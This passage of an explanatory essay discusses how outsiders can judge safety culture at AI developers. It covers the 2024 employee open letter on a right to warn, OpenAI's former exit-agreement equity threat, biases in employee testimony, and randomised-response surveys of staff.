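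Much of what staff know never becomes public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI developers, six of them anonymous, signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focused on illegal conduct, while many of the risks were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline.

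Eleven of the 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI and the other two at Google DeepMind. People tend to recruit signatories among their own colleagues, so this doesn't show that OpenAI was the more careless of the two. Even surveying five randomly chosen employees per site would have revealed little about the nuclear plants, and people who sign open letters are far from a random sample.

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and promised to change the documents. While the threat lasted, outsiders could learn almost nothing from former employees' silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.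 Few people would give up so much for a complaint they didn't believe, but many honest people can't afford to, and a system that relies on such sacrifices will miss their complaints.

Current employees are biased in their company's favour, because many own shares that would lose value if the public thought the company was careless. Their criticism therefore deserves more weight than their praise. A former employee who has joined a competitor may gain from criticising their old employer, and even a sincere critic may have seen only one team.

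### A survey of AI developers

Nobody seems to have published a survey of staff at the leading AI developers comparable to the one at the nuclear plants. The largest developers have thousands of employees, which should be enough for such a survey, but far fewer people test models for dangerous capabilities. In a team of ten, a manager could often guess who had given the only critical answer.

A survey method called randomised response gives employees some protection when they answer sensitive questions. Suppose 200 employees are asked, "Has anyone pressed you to cut a safety test short this year?" Each tosses a coin in private and answers yes if it lands heads, or truthfully if it lands tails. If 120 people answer yes, about 100 of those answers come from the coin. The other 20 come from the roughly 100 people who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff have felt such pressure. No individual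 yes shows for certain that the person was pressed. The coin toss also makes the estimate less precise. The margin of error here is about 14 percentage points either way, and with only ten people the result would be useless.

Coin tosses protect employees from their managers, but they don't stop managers from coaching them on how to answer. The nuclear researchers published correlations rather than individual plants' scores, so no plant could gain customers by scoring well. If enterprise clients began to choose AI models by their developers' staff surveys, a developer concerned mainly with its image would have a reason to remind employees, before they answered, that poor results could lower the value of their shares. Almost all employees might then give their managers nearly the highest score, as nuclear plant employees did on questions about personal responsibility.

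Developers would find it harder to coach employees' answers about events than their answers about attitudes. An employee can easily agree that "safety comes first here", but it is harder to make up the last time a test result delayed a launch, especially if colleagues answering separately have to name the same occasion.
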